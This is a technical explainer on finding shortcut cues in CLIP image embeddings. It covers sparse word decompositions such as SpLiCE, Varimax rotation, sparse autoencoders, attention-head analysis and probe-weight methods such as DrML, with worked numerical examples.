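Take three concept vectors at right angles to each other, "bird", "water" and "boat", and an image with $z=(0.80,\,0.60,\,0.05)$, whose length is 1 after rounding. These numbers are invented. Because the vectors are at right angles, we can solve for each weight separately. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives $2(w_j-c_j\cdot z)+2\lambda=0$, so

$$w_j=\max(0,\;c_j\cdot z-\lambda).$$

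| Concept | Match $c_j\cdot z$ | Weight at $\lambda=0.02$ | Weight at $\lambda=0.2$ | Weight at $\lambda=0.65$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bird | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| water | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0 |
| boat | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

At $\lambda=0.2$ the weak concept "boat" disappears, and the two remaining words together still have a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the image. At $\lambda=0.65$ the background word "water" disappears too. The penalty also subtracts $\lambda$ from every remaining weight, so weights of 0.60 and 0.40 do not mean that the image is 60% bird and 40% water.

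Real concept vectors overlap, so giving weight to one word can keep another off the list. Suppose the third coordinate now stands for a shoreline, and "lake", with vector $(0,\,0.8,\,0.6)$, replaces "boat". The match between "lake" and the image is 0.51, far above the penalty $\lambda = 0.2$. But a word enters the list only if its match with the remainder $z-Cw$, computed without that word, exceeds $\lambda$. After "bird" and "water" get their weights, the remainder is $(0.20,\,0.20,\,0.05)$. Its match with "lake" is 0.19, so "lake" gets no weight.

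In a second photograph with more shoreline, $z=(0.80,\,0.50,\,0.33)$, the solution is 0.60 for "bird", 0.40 for "lake" and 0 for "water". The two pictures have similar backgrounds, but their word lists share no background word. Over a whole class, the weight of a single shortcut can therefore be split among "water", "lake", "pond" and "shore", so each looks unimportant. An auditor should add the weights of related words before ranking them.

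In *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*, Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026) trained sparse classifiers to predict the setting of a video, such as cooking or sports, from its concept weights. The classifiers used an average of 633 concepts with SpLiCE's weights and 28.5 with weights from their own method, GRACE. GRACE learns a single mapping for all images, while SpLiCE fits each image separately. SpLiCE's weights predicted the setting better, with a mean average precision of 86.1 against 72.5, so they did contain the information, but it was spread across many concepts.

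### When such a decomposition exists

Bhalla and colleagues prove that an image embedding is exactly a sparse, non-negative sum of word embeddings under four conditions:

1. Each image contains only a few concepts.
2. The encoders ignore everything that is not a concept, such as camera angle or sentence structure, and are linear in the concepts.
3. An image and a text with the same concepts have the same embedding.
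4. Each basic concept corresponds to a single word.

The proof starts from the second condition, under which the image embedding is a sum of one vector per concept, each multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The third condition lets us replace each image vector with a text vector, and the fourth ensures that the text is a word. The first keeps the sum short. The appendix lists five conditions because it splits the second into two.

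None of the four conditions holds exactly. For example, no single word means "butter chicken", although two-word phrases help. The modality gap violates the third condition, and centring only partly corrects this. Peirone and colleagues argue that images and texts have such different geometries that word vectors can never fully rebuild an image embedding. The theorem therefore explains why SpLiCE could work, but how well it works has to be measured by experiment.

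Linearity is the condition that matters most, and Bhalla and colleagues tested it by joining two images into one picture. They wrote the embedding of the joined picture as a weighted sum of the embeddings of its two parts. The weights came out near 0.5, and the sum had a cosine of about 0.76 with the true embedding. We would expect equal weights by symmetry, so the cosine is more informative. It is well above the cosine expected if the sum came from two unrelated images, which would be about 0.37 if the average cosine between images is 0.3, and near zero if all embeddings had been centred. But a cosine of 0.76 means that the sum captures only 58% of the embedding's squared length ($0.76^2$), so linearity is a rough approximation. Joined pictures are also a simpler case than a photo of a bird in front of a lake, where the bird hides part of the lake.

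### Do the words describe the images?

The lists are mostly sensible for individual photographs. Bhalla and colleagues tested this in a user study with 20 random ImageNet images. Participants rated the top six concepts from SpLiCE and from two other methods on a scale of 1 to 5. One of the other methods was a label-free concept bottleneck model, a classifier trained to base its decisions on named concepts. Participants significantly preferred SpLiCE's words for relevance to the image and for informativeness.

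The study used only images the model had classified correctly, but shortcuts matter most in images it gets wrong. More fundamentally, a good description of a picture would score well even if it were unrelated to the embedding. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar, 2025) found that many visually convincing explanations of this general type do not represent the model's computation.

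Deleting a word and observing the consequences is a better test. Bhalla and colleagues did this with photographs from CelebA, setting the weights for glasses to zero:

| Classifier | Glasses, before | Glasses, after | Gender, before | Gender, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot on the rebuilt embedding | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Linear probe on the concept weights | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

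Accuracy on glasses fell much more than accuracy on gender, so the weights do carry the meaning that their labels suggest. But accuracy on glasses didn't fall to 0.50, the level of chance, so some information about glasses must remain in the weights of other words, as the lake did in the example above. The same kind of edit to a probe on Waterbirds required removing "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and every phrase containing "forest".

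### From single images to suspects

A shortcut is a pattern across many images, so the next step is to average the weights over each class. For class $k$ with $n_k$ images and concept $j$,

$$\bar w_{k,j}=\frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\in k}w_{i,j}.$$

Sorting the concepts by this average gives a profile of the class. The auditor crosses out the words that define the class or describe its normal parts. The remaining words may be spurious cues, and those with a much lower average in the other classes deserve attention first, since a concept that is equally common in every class can't help a classifier tell the classes apart.

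In ImageNet's "bakery" class, the second most common concept was "cupcake", and 7 of the 50 photographs were close-ups of cupcakes. The profiles of the two elephant classes included "jungle", "kerala" and "africa", so they describe where the animals live as well as the animals themselves. On Waterbirds, where the shortcut is known, "bamboo" had the highest average weight of any concept for the training images of landbirds.

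Some words reflect CLIP's associations rather than what the photographs show. In the "kimono" class, "doll" was the seventh most common concept, although every picture showed a real person. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that this comes from a bias in CLIP or in the captions it was trained on. Peirone and colleagues report similar cases with GRACE, whose strongest concept for "rickshaw" was "tokyo" and which gave "casio g" for digital clocks, cassette players and oscilloscopes. Looking at the pictures is the only way to tell whether a word like "tokyo" reflects the dataset or the encoder. Even a concept that is absent from the pictures may affect a classifier that takes the embedding as input.

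Across several datasets, nouns received most of the weight in the profiles, while verbs and adjectives were fewer and had lower weights. Bhalla and colleagues think nouns may absorb the information that these other words would convey, as "lemon" already implies yellow. An auditor can expect "beach" to show up more readily than "dark" or "blurry".

### Swimwear and deserts in CIFAR100

The best-known use of these profiles is an audit of CIFAR100. Bhalla and colleagues compared its "man" and "woman" classes and found "swimwear" and "bra" among the ten most common concepts for women. The only clothing words in the top 50 for men were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". They then checked the pictures by hand and found that at least 70 of the 600 images of women show swimwear or underwear, which rules out the explanation that applies to the dolls.

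This finding about the data is convincing, but it doesn't establish how much a classifier could gain from using swimwear. Suppose that exactly 70 of the 600 women and none of the men are in swimwear. A classifier that used only swimwear would then recognise 12% of the women and all of the men, for an accuracy of 56% on balanced data, barely better than guessing. Swimwear might still mislead a classifier badly on the rare picture of a man at the beach, but testing this would require collecting such pictures.

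The second example is "desert", which had higher weights for camels than for kangaroos. The correlation is probably real, but the weights alone can't show how often the camels stand in a desert, because CLIP itself links camels with deserts, as Dai and Joshi found.

This link can also hide a background. Suppose that the word vector for "camel" is 0.8 camel's body and 0.6 desert, and that a photograph of a camel in a desert has the same coordinates. With $\lambda=0.2$, "camel" gets a weight of 0.8. The remainder is $(0.16,\,0.12)$, and its desert component is below $\lambda$, so "camel" is the only word on the list. If we delete "camel" from the vocabulary, "desert" gets a weight of 0.4. In CIFAR100, "desert" evidently still got some weight alongside the class name, but for other classes the background might be missed. Running the decomposition again without the class names and their synonyms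 is therefore worthwhile.

### What the list leaves out

Replacing an embedding with its list of words loses information, and how much depends on the measure. Bhalla and colleagues rebuilt embeddings from 20–35 words and used them for zero-shot classification. Accuracy stayed at 96% on STL10, which has ten broad classes, and fell from 67% to 66% on SUN397, a set of scenes. It fell more on VOC2007, from 92% to 83%. With 512 words per image, the rebuilt embeddings matched the zero-shot accuracy of the originals, even on ImageNet.

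Later comparisons are less favourable. With a CLIP ViT-B/32 encoder, Peirone and colleagues found that SpLiCE reduced ImageNet accuracy from 61.9% to 42.9%. The rebuilt embeddings' *faithfulness*, the extent to which they preserve the original predictions, right or wrong, was only 51.3%. Faithfulness matters more than accuracy for an audit, because the auditor wants to explain what the classifier does with the original embedding. On Flickr30k, a set of captioned photographs, the right caption ranked first for 67.2% of the original embeddings and 36.4% of the rebuilt ones.

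Much of the disagreement comes from ImageNet's many animal breeds, such as "boston bull", that common words can't describe. Adding the class names to SpLiCE's vocabulary raised its accuracy considerably. But leaving them out is meant to expose backgrounds, so the best vocabulary for accuracy may not be the best one for finding shortcuts.

Two newer methods do somewhat better on ImageNet. GRACE reached 48.0% accuracy and 60.2% faithfulness. EXPLAIN-R, from *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model*, builds a substitute embedding from concepts found in machine-written captions. It reached 50.8% accuracy but only 50.2% faithfulness in the same comparison. None of the three methods comes close to fully describing the embedding.

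SpLiCE does poorly on cosine similarity with the original embedding. In experiments by Bhalla and colleagues, vocabularies of learned vectors, which have no words attached, gave closer matches, although the word vocabulary was better for zero-shot classification. Larger encoders may be harder to describe. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports consistently lower cosine similarities for ViT-L/14, which has 768 coordinates, than for ViT-B/32 at the same number of concepts.

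Zero-shot classification can stay accurate even when the cosine between $z$ and its reconstruction $Cw$ is low. The words leave out the residual $r=z-Cw$. The solution guarantees $c_j\cdot r\le\lambda$ for every word in the vocabulary, so no word matches $r$ strongly. The class phrases are also text, and most of them will match $r$ weakly too. Removing $r$ therefore changes the class scores only slightly, and the highest-scoring class often stays the same.

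### Could the lost part hold a shortcut?

A linear probe's weights, by contrast, can point in any direction, including along $r$. Good zero-shot accuracy is therefore no evidence that the words cover everything a probe might use.

SpLiCE can miss a weak but consistent cue. Suppose every waterbird image has a match of 0.15 with "mist" and landbird images have none. With a penalty of 0.2, SpLiCE removes "mist" from every image, so the word's average weight is zero. A probe trained on the full embeddings could still use the cue to separate the classes. Lowering $\lambda$ would reveal it, but the lists would be longer and noisier.

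The other possibility is that the cue has no name. The second condition above requires that CLIP's embeddings not depend on how a photograph was taken, but they do. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained linear classifiers on the embeddings of 47 encoders to predict technical properties of the images. For CLIP-style models, the classifiers could predict the level of JPEG compression, sharpening and resizing with over 80% accuracy. Guessing would give 17% for compression, which had six levels, and 33% for sharpening and resizing. Even after masking 95% of each photograph, the researchers could identify the camera's manufacturer more often than chance.

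Such traces can affect an image's nearest neighbours and any classification based on them. For one CLIP model, 70% of an image's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera (smartphone or not), compared with 54% for DINOv2. Ramos and colleagues also classified images by their nearest neighbours after compressing images of the correct class to a different level from the test image and images of all other classes to the same level as the test image. Accuracy fell, and CLIP-style models were the most sensitive.

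A hospital or a nature reserve could easily have such a correlation if one camera took most of the pictures of one class. SpLiCE would probably miss it. Its vocabulary includes a few words about photography, such as "closeup", but people don't write compression levels in captions. Ramos and colleagues studied complete embeddings, so it is only an inference that these traces end up in $r$. An auditor can test this by training one probe on the rebuilt embeddings and another on $r$ alone. If the probe on $r$ predicts the classes well, the words are missing information that helps distinguish the classes. That information could be a legitimate detail, such as the shape of a beak, so a high score doesn't prove a shortcut, and the auditor still has to inspect the images.

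### Why a frequent concept is only a suspect

SpLiCE analyzes embeddings without using the classifier, so *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes it as a method for interpretation, not classification. Researchers now apply it where there is no image classifier, such as to embeddings of learned text prompts in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (2026) and of geographic locations in *What's in an Earth Embedding?* (2026).

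A concept can therefore rank high in a class profile even though the probe does not use it. The profile would be the same for another probe that was trained on the same images and relies on the concept.

Ranking concepts by average weight can also miss a shortcut that is rare. If a concept appears in a share $s$ of a class's images, with a mean weight of $m$ in those images, its average weight over the whole class is $sm$. Suppose that "signature" appears in 2% of the waterbird pictures with a weight of 0.3, and "beach" in 60% with a weight of 0.1. "Signature" then averages 0.006 and "beach" 0.06, so "beach" ranks far higher. But if no landbird picture has a signature, "signature" could still be a shortcut. A list of the top seven concepts, the number that Bhalla and colleagues display for each class, would probably not include it.

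Ranking concepts by the ratio between classes brings rare ones to the top, but also coincidences. A word that appears in one waterbird picture and no landbird picture has an infinite ratio. Statistical tests help only in part, because with 15,000 words, a test at the 1% level could flag up to 150 by chance. A sensible compromise is to require a minimum number of images, say 20, and then inspect those images. The weights can also be used to find counterexamples easily, by sorting the landbirds by "signature" or the waterbirds by "forest". If the classifier does much worse on these images than on the rest of their class, the suspicion becomes considerably stronger.

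## Finding concepts without a fixed word list

SpLiCE can only report concepts in its vocabulary, so it would miss a cue such as the level of JPEG compression. An auditor can avoid this limit by finding directions in the embedding space first and naming them afterwards. Even if no phrase fits a direction, the auditor can sort the images by their projection onto it, look at those at the top and compare their cameras, dates or file sizes.

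*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* gives a theoretical reason for working in this order. It proves that a decomposition into words will always have some error if no combination of the word vectors can reproduce the true concepts. This is a weak argument against SpLiCE, because its 15,000 word vectors could almost certainly reproduce any embedding if SpLiCE did not restrict their weights.

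### Rotating the main directions of variation

The same paper's method, introduced in June 2025, needs only a matrix $A$ with one image embedding per row. It rescales the matrix to limit the effect of outliers, then applies *singular value decomposition* (SVD), which writes the matrix as $A\approx UDV^\top$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, $D$ holds the strength of each direction in the data, and $UD$ holds each image's coordinates along them. The method keeps only the $k$ strongest directions, 50 out of 512 in the main experiments.

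These directions are often hard to interpret because each mixes several concepts. The method therefore rotates them together by a matrix $R$, which gives the concept vectors $Y=VR$ and the concept weights $Z=UDR$. The product $ZY^\top$ still equals $UDV^\top$, so the rotation changes the axes without losing any further information. Among all rotations, *Varimax* picks the one that maximises

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Z_{ij}^4-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}Z_{ij}^2\Big)^2\right],$$

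which is the variance of each concept's squared weights, added up over the concepts. The sum is large when each concept has high weights in some images and weights near zero in the rest.

Here is an invented example with two images and two concepts at right angles, "gull" and "bamboo":

| Image | Gull | Bamboo | SVD direction 1 | SVD direction 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close-up of a gull | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
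| Bamboo grove | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.85 | −0.57 |

SVD starts with the direction that captures the most squared length, which here lies halfway between gull and bamboo. Both images score the same on it, so it doesn't separate them. Both have squared weights of 0.72 on direction 1 and 0.32 on direction 2, so the Varimax sum is zero. Turning the axes by 45 degrees recovers the gull and bamboo columns. Each column then has squared weights of 1 and 0.04, with a variance of 0.23, so the sum reaches its maximum of 0.46.

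To name a concept, the auditor can view the images with the highest weights or project a pool of text embeddings onto $Y$ and take the highest-scoring descriptions. The text pool limits the possible names but not the directions. For one randomly chosen ImageNet concept, the top descriptions mentioned drumsticks, bassoon reeds, a pencil factory and a set of screwdrivers. The common element seems to be long, thin objects, though none of the descriptions mentions this.

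*Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* proves that Varimax recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and sign, under certain assumptions. One is that the weights have heavy tails, with most values near zero and a few large ones. Another is that the weights of different concepts are independent. This is a problem for an audit, because a spurious correlation is a dependence between two concepts. If the weights of "waterbird" and "water" were always proportional, the two would form a single direction and no rotation could separate them. Counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land, make separation possible. The Waterbirds training set has 240 counterexamples, and on it the method found some concepts that describe species and others that describe habitats.

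SVD can also miss rare cues, as SpLiCE's class averages can, because it ranks directions by their total squared weight. A signature that appears in 2% of the images could easily fall outside the top 50 directions. Keeping more directions helps, but also lets in more noise.

The paper tests statistically whether a set of embeddings has any preferred directions by comparing it with copies in which each row has a random rotation. ImageNet embeddings clearly differed from these copies, while embeddings of white-noise images did not (p-values of 0.62 and 0.81 for two versions of the test). A positive result applies to the whole set of embeddings and does not confirm that each of the 50 concepts is meaningful.

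### Sparse autoencoders

SVD can't return more directions than the embedding has coordinates, although images surely contain more than 512 concepts. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a larger set of directions and uses only a few for each image. For an embedding $z$ it computes

$$s=\max\big(0,\;W_e(z-b)+\beta\big),\qquad \hat z=b+W_d\,s,$$

where the first equation is the encoder and the second the decoder. Each entry $s_j$ is the activation of one *unit*, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the unit's direction, so $s_j$ serves as a concept weight. Training adjusts both matrices and the offsets $b$ and $\beta$ to lower

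$$\lVert z-\hat z\rVert_2^2+\lambda\sum_j s_j .$$

The objective resembles SpLiCE's, but the autoencoder learns its directions instead of taking them from words, and its encoder computes all the weights in one step instead of solving a new optimization problem for each image. A common variant drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest activations. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (Morelli, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) uses this variant. Researchers also train autoencoders on the image encoder's hidden layers, which have a separate vector for each image patch, so the activations show where in the image a unit responds.

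Training the autoencoder requires no labels, but its units come without names. People usually name a unit by looking at the images that activate it most. Comparing its direction with text embeddings is less reliable because of the modality gap. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Papadimitriou and colleagues that most units respond only to images or only to text, even if the autoencoder trains on both. Qin and colleagues instead build sparsity into CLIP's own training by making its embeddings non-negative and expanding them to 55,296 coordinates. Fewer than 1% of the coordinates are active for a given input, and zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet is 77.1%, against 78.0% for an ordinary CLIP model trained on the same data. Because this method produces a new model, it can't be used to audit an existing one.

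A plausible label also doesn't prove that a unit represents something the model learned. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes autoencoders trained on a language model with random weights. Their units could still score well on an automatic test of labels, though few reappeared when training started from a different random seed.

Once the units have labels, the auditor must decide which are suspicious. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) selects units whose average activation on images with the spurious attribute exceeds that on images without it by some threshold. This requires a label for the attribute, so it can only find shortcuts that are already known. *From What to How* instead starts from the classes and searches for internal components that contribute far more than expected to confident predictions of an ImageNet class. It found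 over 220 failures, which include spurious visual correlations, text in the image and ambiguous class names such as "crane", so not all of them are shortcuts.

### Do the same units come back?

Two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds often learn different units. If a suspicious unit appears in only one of them, it may be an accident of training. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 12,288 units on CLIP's ViT-B/16, using about 1.2 million images. Only about 4,000 of a standard autoencoder's units had a close match in the other runs, meaning an average cosine similarity above 0.7.

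Two units can point in similar directions but respond to different parts of an image, so they may not play similar roles. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested this by removing a unit's contribution from a hidden layer, separately removing that of its match, and comparing the resulting changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. In SigLIP, 41% of pairs passed, compared with 12% and 70% in two settings with DINOv2. No pair passed when Li shuffled the matches.

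An auditor wants units to reappear in every run, but only 211 of the 640 SigLIP units had a passing match in all four other autoencoders. Li trained the autoencoders on only 4,000 images, so more data might improve the result. The instability doesn't seem to come mainly from one run splitting a unit into several, because allowing a weighted mixture of all the second autoencoder's units raised the number of passing SigLIP pairs only from 1,057 to 1,104, out of 2,560.

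Choi and colleagues think the one-step encoder causes part of the problem. Their alternative finds the best weights for each image separately, much as SpLiCE does, and penalises near-duplicate directions that are active together. This more than doubled the number of consistent units on CLIP, to about 9,000. The new units are also narrower: the standard autoencoder had one unit for beer bottles, while theirs had several for details such as bottle necks and bubbles. This makes audits harder, because a shortcut spread over several narrow units is easier to overlook, just as a water background can be easy to miss when SpLiCE's lists split it between "lake" and "pond".

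Some reports of stable autoencoders are less convincing. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) points out that the runs behind one prominent claim all used the same starting values for the decoder. Runs that begin with the same directions may well end with similar ones, so a fair test has to vary the starting values too.

An autoencoder is also tied to one version of the encoder. Morelli and colleagues trained one on the original CLIP and applied it to the model after ordinary fine-tuning. Only 19% of the units active before fine-tuning remained active, and the reconstruction was worse than predicting a vector of zeros. Anyone auditing a fine-tuned model should therefore train a new autoencoder. Autoencoder quality also varies between original models. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports poorly interpretable units for CLIP models trained on one caption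 dataset, although the same procedure worked for models trained on another.

### Splitting the embedding by attention head

The methods so far infer directions from data, but CLIP's vision transformer also has parts that one can examine individually. Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which copy information between patches, and a feed-forward network, which processes each patch separately. Both add their output to a running total, and the final total for a special summary token becomes the image embedding. Up to rescaling, the embedding is a sum with one term per head, plus terms for the feed-forward networks and the starting value. A class score is a dot product with the embedding, so it splits into the same terms. If one head contributes 0.12 of a waterbird score of 0.30 (invented numbers), that head is worth examining.

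In 2023, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt used this sum in a method called TextSpan. TextSpan records each head's output over a large set of images and finds texts that match those outputs. A person then reads the texts and labels the head, for example as "colours" or "locations".

The texts don't always support a label. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) lists five texts for each head. For one head they mention siblings, a young person, three people, a woman and a man, so "people" is an obvious label. Another head, labelled "body parts", has texts about a leg, a procession, a monochrome portrait, wings in motion and a reading nook. Removing a head like that could affect several unrelated concepts.

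Yeo, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing CLIP*, avoid manual labels by using CLIP's mistakes. They take counterexamples, such as waterbirds on land, and record which head contributes most to the choice between the two classes for each image. They then compare the images CLIP gets wrong with those it gets right. A head that contributes most in, say, 60% of the wrong predictions but only 15% of the right ones probably carries the background, while one that contributes most in 20% of the wrong predictions and 55% of the right ones probably carries the bird. The auditor has to know the background of each image, or let CLIP predict it, so the method locates a shortcut that someone already suspects.

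Yeo and colleagues also found that a head can link the background to the class without being the main source of information about the background. When they had CLIP classify the background instead of the bird, a different head contributed most. Removing that head damaged background classification much more than removing the head they had identified from CLIP's mistakes. A text label such as "habitat" could fit both heads, so an auditor can't use it to tell which one causes the errors. But in the paper's tests on gender and occupation, the same heads played both roles.

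### Reading a head's weights without images

TextSpan's labels depend on the images used to produce them. If those images contain no beaches, a head that responds to beaches may get a different label. SITH, the method that Gentile and colleagues published in March 2026, uses only the model's weights. An attention head does two separate things: its attention pattern determines which patches it takes information from, and its *value-output matrix* $W_{VO}$ determines what it copies. The matrix is the same for every image, so SITH can decompose it directly:

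$$W_{VO}=\sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top .$$

If a patch vector $x$ contains the direction $u_i$, the head adds $\sigma_i(x\cdot u_i)\,v_i$ to the summary token, multiplied by the attention the patch receives. SITH then maps $v_i$ into the space shared with text and describes it as a short sum of phrases, using the greedy algorithm from the previous section and a large general list of concepts. The last four layers of a ViT-L/14 contain 64 heads with 64 directions each, for a total of 4,096 directions to name.

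Together, the phrases can reveal a concept that is not clear from any one of them. One direction has the phrases "two girls", "doublepack", "two combatants" and "comedy duos", so it seems to represent the number two. Another has "ocean beach", "surf culture" and "catalina island", which an auditor of a bird classifier would want to investigate. Gentile and colleagues checked the names by retrieving the images closest to each direction and having a vision-language model rate how well the images matched the names. The ratings were consistently high. But even with 50 phrases, some directions had no accurate description. Gentile and colleagues suspect that these directions partly encode noise, but they could also encode cues that have no name.

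SITH analyzes weights without images, so it shows what a head can write but not what the head writes for a particular dataset. A large $\sigma_i$ has no effect if the images never contain $u_i$ or the head doesn't attend to the relevant patches. When $x\cdot u_i$ is negative, the head writes the opposite of $v_i$, and opposite directions in CLIP rarely have opposite meanings, so the phrases may describe only half of what the direction does. SITH also leaves out the feed-forward networks. It has no information about the classifier's task, so Gentile and colleagues ask a language model which directions are irrelevant to that task.

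Its directions survive fine-tuning better than an autoencoder's units. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets and birds and found that the heads' main directions barely moved. This can be consistent with the failure Morelli and colleagues observed, because small changes in many layers can add up to a large change in the final embedding.

### Concept circuits as detectors

Most of these methods rely on a person, a language model or a set of attribute labels to decide which concepts are suspicious. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (Chen, Li and Peng, September 2026) proposes an automatic rule that flags a concept if it strongly influences a class but rarely appears with that class in unbiased data.

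To measure influence they train a *cross-layer transcoder*. Like a sparse autoencoder it has sparse units, but it predicts the output of each feed-forward network instead of rebuilding its own input. With $x^l$ for the input to the network in layer $l$ and $\phi$ for a function that sets small values to zero,

$$s^l=\phi(W_{\text{enc}}^l x^l),\qquad \hat y^l=\sum_{l'\le l}W_{\text{dec}}^{l'\to l}s^{l'} .$$

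The units in one layer therefore help to predict the outputs of later layers as well. The influence of unit $a$ on a later unit $b$ is a dot product of learned weights,

$$w_{a\to b}=\Big\langle\sum_l W_{\text{dec}}^{a,l},\;W_{\text{enc}}^{b}\Big\rangle ,$$

where the sum runs over the layers between them. Chen and colleagues multiply this by the share of images in which both units are active. The resulting network of units and influences is the *concept circuit*. To check it, they replaced the ten most influential units for each of 50 ImageNet classes with their average activations. CLIP's accuracy fell from 60% to 22%. Choosing the ten by $w_{a\to b}$ alone reduced it only to 48%, and random units did no harm.

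The detection method finds the unit with the most influence on the class score, then counts how often each earlier unit is active together with it in images of the class. The images come from three datasets to reduce the bias of any one. The method labels a high-influence concept "causal" if this co-activation is frequent and spurious if it is rare. It flagged graffiti as spurious for freight cars and bird feeders as spurious for hummingbirds, both of which earlier work had also identified.

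These two classes are the only published evidence for the detector, and the model tested was a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels, not CLIP. Chen and colleagues don't report how many false alarms the detector raises, but some seem likely. They note that units which rarely fire together can have a large $w_{a\to b}$ by accident, and they multiply by co-activation to suppress such pairs. But the detector then searches for a similar pattern, high influence with low co-activation, so it may pick up some of these accidental pairs. It could also flag a legitimate but uncommon feature, such as a bird's juvenile plumage.

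The rule misses correlations that exist in the world. Most photographs of waterbirds show water, so if a classifier relies on water, the rule would classify water as causal. The rule works better for accidents of data collection, such as one photographer's signature, provided the comparison images come from elsewhere. ImageNet is one of the three datasets, so the test is weaker for a model that learned its shortcuts from ImageNet.

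### Data, access and stability

| Method | Data needed | Access needed | Stability of the concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varimax | Unlabelled images | Embeddings | No training; results depend on the images and on $k$ |
| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled images | Embeddings or a hidden layer | About a third of units recur across runs on CLIP and SigLIP, by different criteria |
| TextSpan | Unlabelled images, texts | Output of each head | Heads are fixed; labels depend on images and texts |
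| Yeo and colleagues | Counterexamples with known classes and backgrounds | Output of each head | Heads are fixed; the ranking depends on the counterexamples |
| SITH | Texts only | Weights | Same weights give the same directions |
| Concept circuits | Many unlabelled images, plus images of the class from several sources | All layers | No comparison between training runs |

An auditor who receives only embeddings, for example from a paid service, can use only Varimax and autoencoders. An auditor with access to the weights can also use SITH to list, with little compute, what the encoder's heads can represent before collecting any images.

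Experimenters have used all six approaches to remove the background from Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy rose each time. However, they knew in advance that the background was the shortcut. For Varimax, they identified the background concepts using texts that paired a bird type with a background type. These results show that the directions contain the background, but not that an auditor without this knowledge would have singled it out among 50 concepts or 12,000 units.

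Checking whether concepts are stable is straightforward when the method can be repeated. With Varimax, one can split the images in half, decompose each half and keep the concepts that appear in both. With autoencoders, one can train several using different seeds and starting values, then compare the images that activate each matched pair of units. A unit that recurs may still be irrelevant to the classifier, and a rare shortcut may fail to recur because each half of the data contains too few examples of it.

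## Reading shortcuts from the weights of a linear probe

A concept can be present in the embeddings without affecting a classifier's decisions. For a linear probe, an auditor can use the weights to check whether it does, because a concept raises a class's score if the concept's direction has a positive dot product with that class's weight vector. This check needs no test images, so it works even if the data contain no counterexamples to the correlation.

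The easiest way to get a concept's direction is to embed its name. This only makes sense if a probe trained on images also makes reasonable predictions for text.

### Giving text to a classifier of images

In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings to recognise 80 kinds of object in COCO photographs, then tested it on the embeddings of captions. Its macro F1 score, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms, fell from 67.9% on images to 54.3% on captions. Subtracting each modality's mean embedding raised the caption score to 61.7%. Part of the remaining gap probably arises because captions rarely mention every object in a picture. On ImageNet, where the texts named the class, accuracy was higher on text (85.2%) than on images (70.9%).

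The classifier's answers for images and captions agreed 96.4% of the time, but a classifier with random weights already reached 86.4%.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that the modality gap does no harm under certain conditions. Suppose that each caption embedding equals its image embedding minus a constant vector, $t=z-g$, and that $g$ is at right angles to all the directions in which images differ. Every image can then be written as $z=z_\perp+\tau g$ with the same $\tau$. Suppose also that the $z_\perp$ average to zero, and that the probe minimises squared error on centred class labels, with a penalty on large weights. The error splits into two terms:

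$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wz-y\rVert^2=\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wz_\perp-y\rVert^2+\tau^2\lVert Wg\rVert^2 .$$

Only the second term involves $Wg$, and both that term and the penalty are smallest when $Wg=0$. Therefore $Wt=Wz-Wg=Wz$, and the probe gives a caption the same scores as its image. All images have the same coordinate along $g$, so this coordinate can't help separate the classes, and training gives it zero weight.

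In practice, probes usually minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error, and the gap between image and text embeddings isn't exactly constant. On COCO, the average cosine similarity with the overall gap was 0.94 for the gap of a class, but only 0.70 for the gap between a single image and its caption. Text is therefore a better substitute for the average image of a class than for a single image. This is good enough for many audits, which are about classes.

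### DrML and its list of candidates

Zhang and colleagues built a detector on this result, called DrML. The auditor lists attributes that might matter, such as places, and writes texts that combine them, for example "a photo of a gull on the ocean". The probe classifies the texts. An attribute's *influence* on a class is the average change in the predicted probability when the attribute is added:

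$$s_k(a)=\sum_{F\subseteq A\setminus\{a\}}\frac{|F|!\,(|A|-|F|-1)!}{|A|!}\,\big(p_k(F\cup\{a\})-p_k(F)\big).$$

Here $A$ is the full set of attributes and $p_k(F)$ is the average probability of class $k$ for texts with the attributes in $F$. The weights are those of the *Shapley value*, a standard way to divide an effect among several causes. In an example with two attributes, "ocean" and "flying", the probability of "waterbird" is 0.50 with neither, 0.80 with only "ocean", 0.60 with only "flying" and 0.84 with both. "Ocean" adds 0.30 on its own and 0.24 after "flying", so its influence is the average of the two, 0.27.

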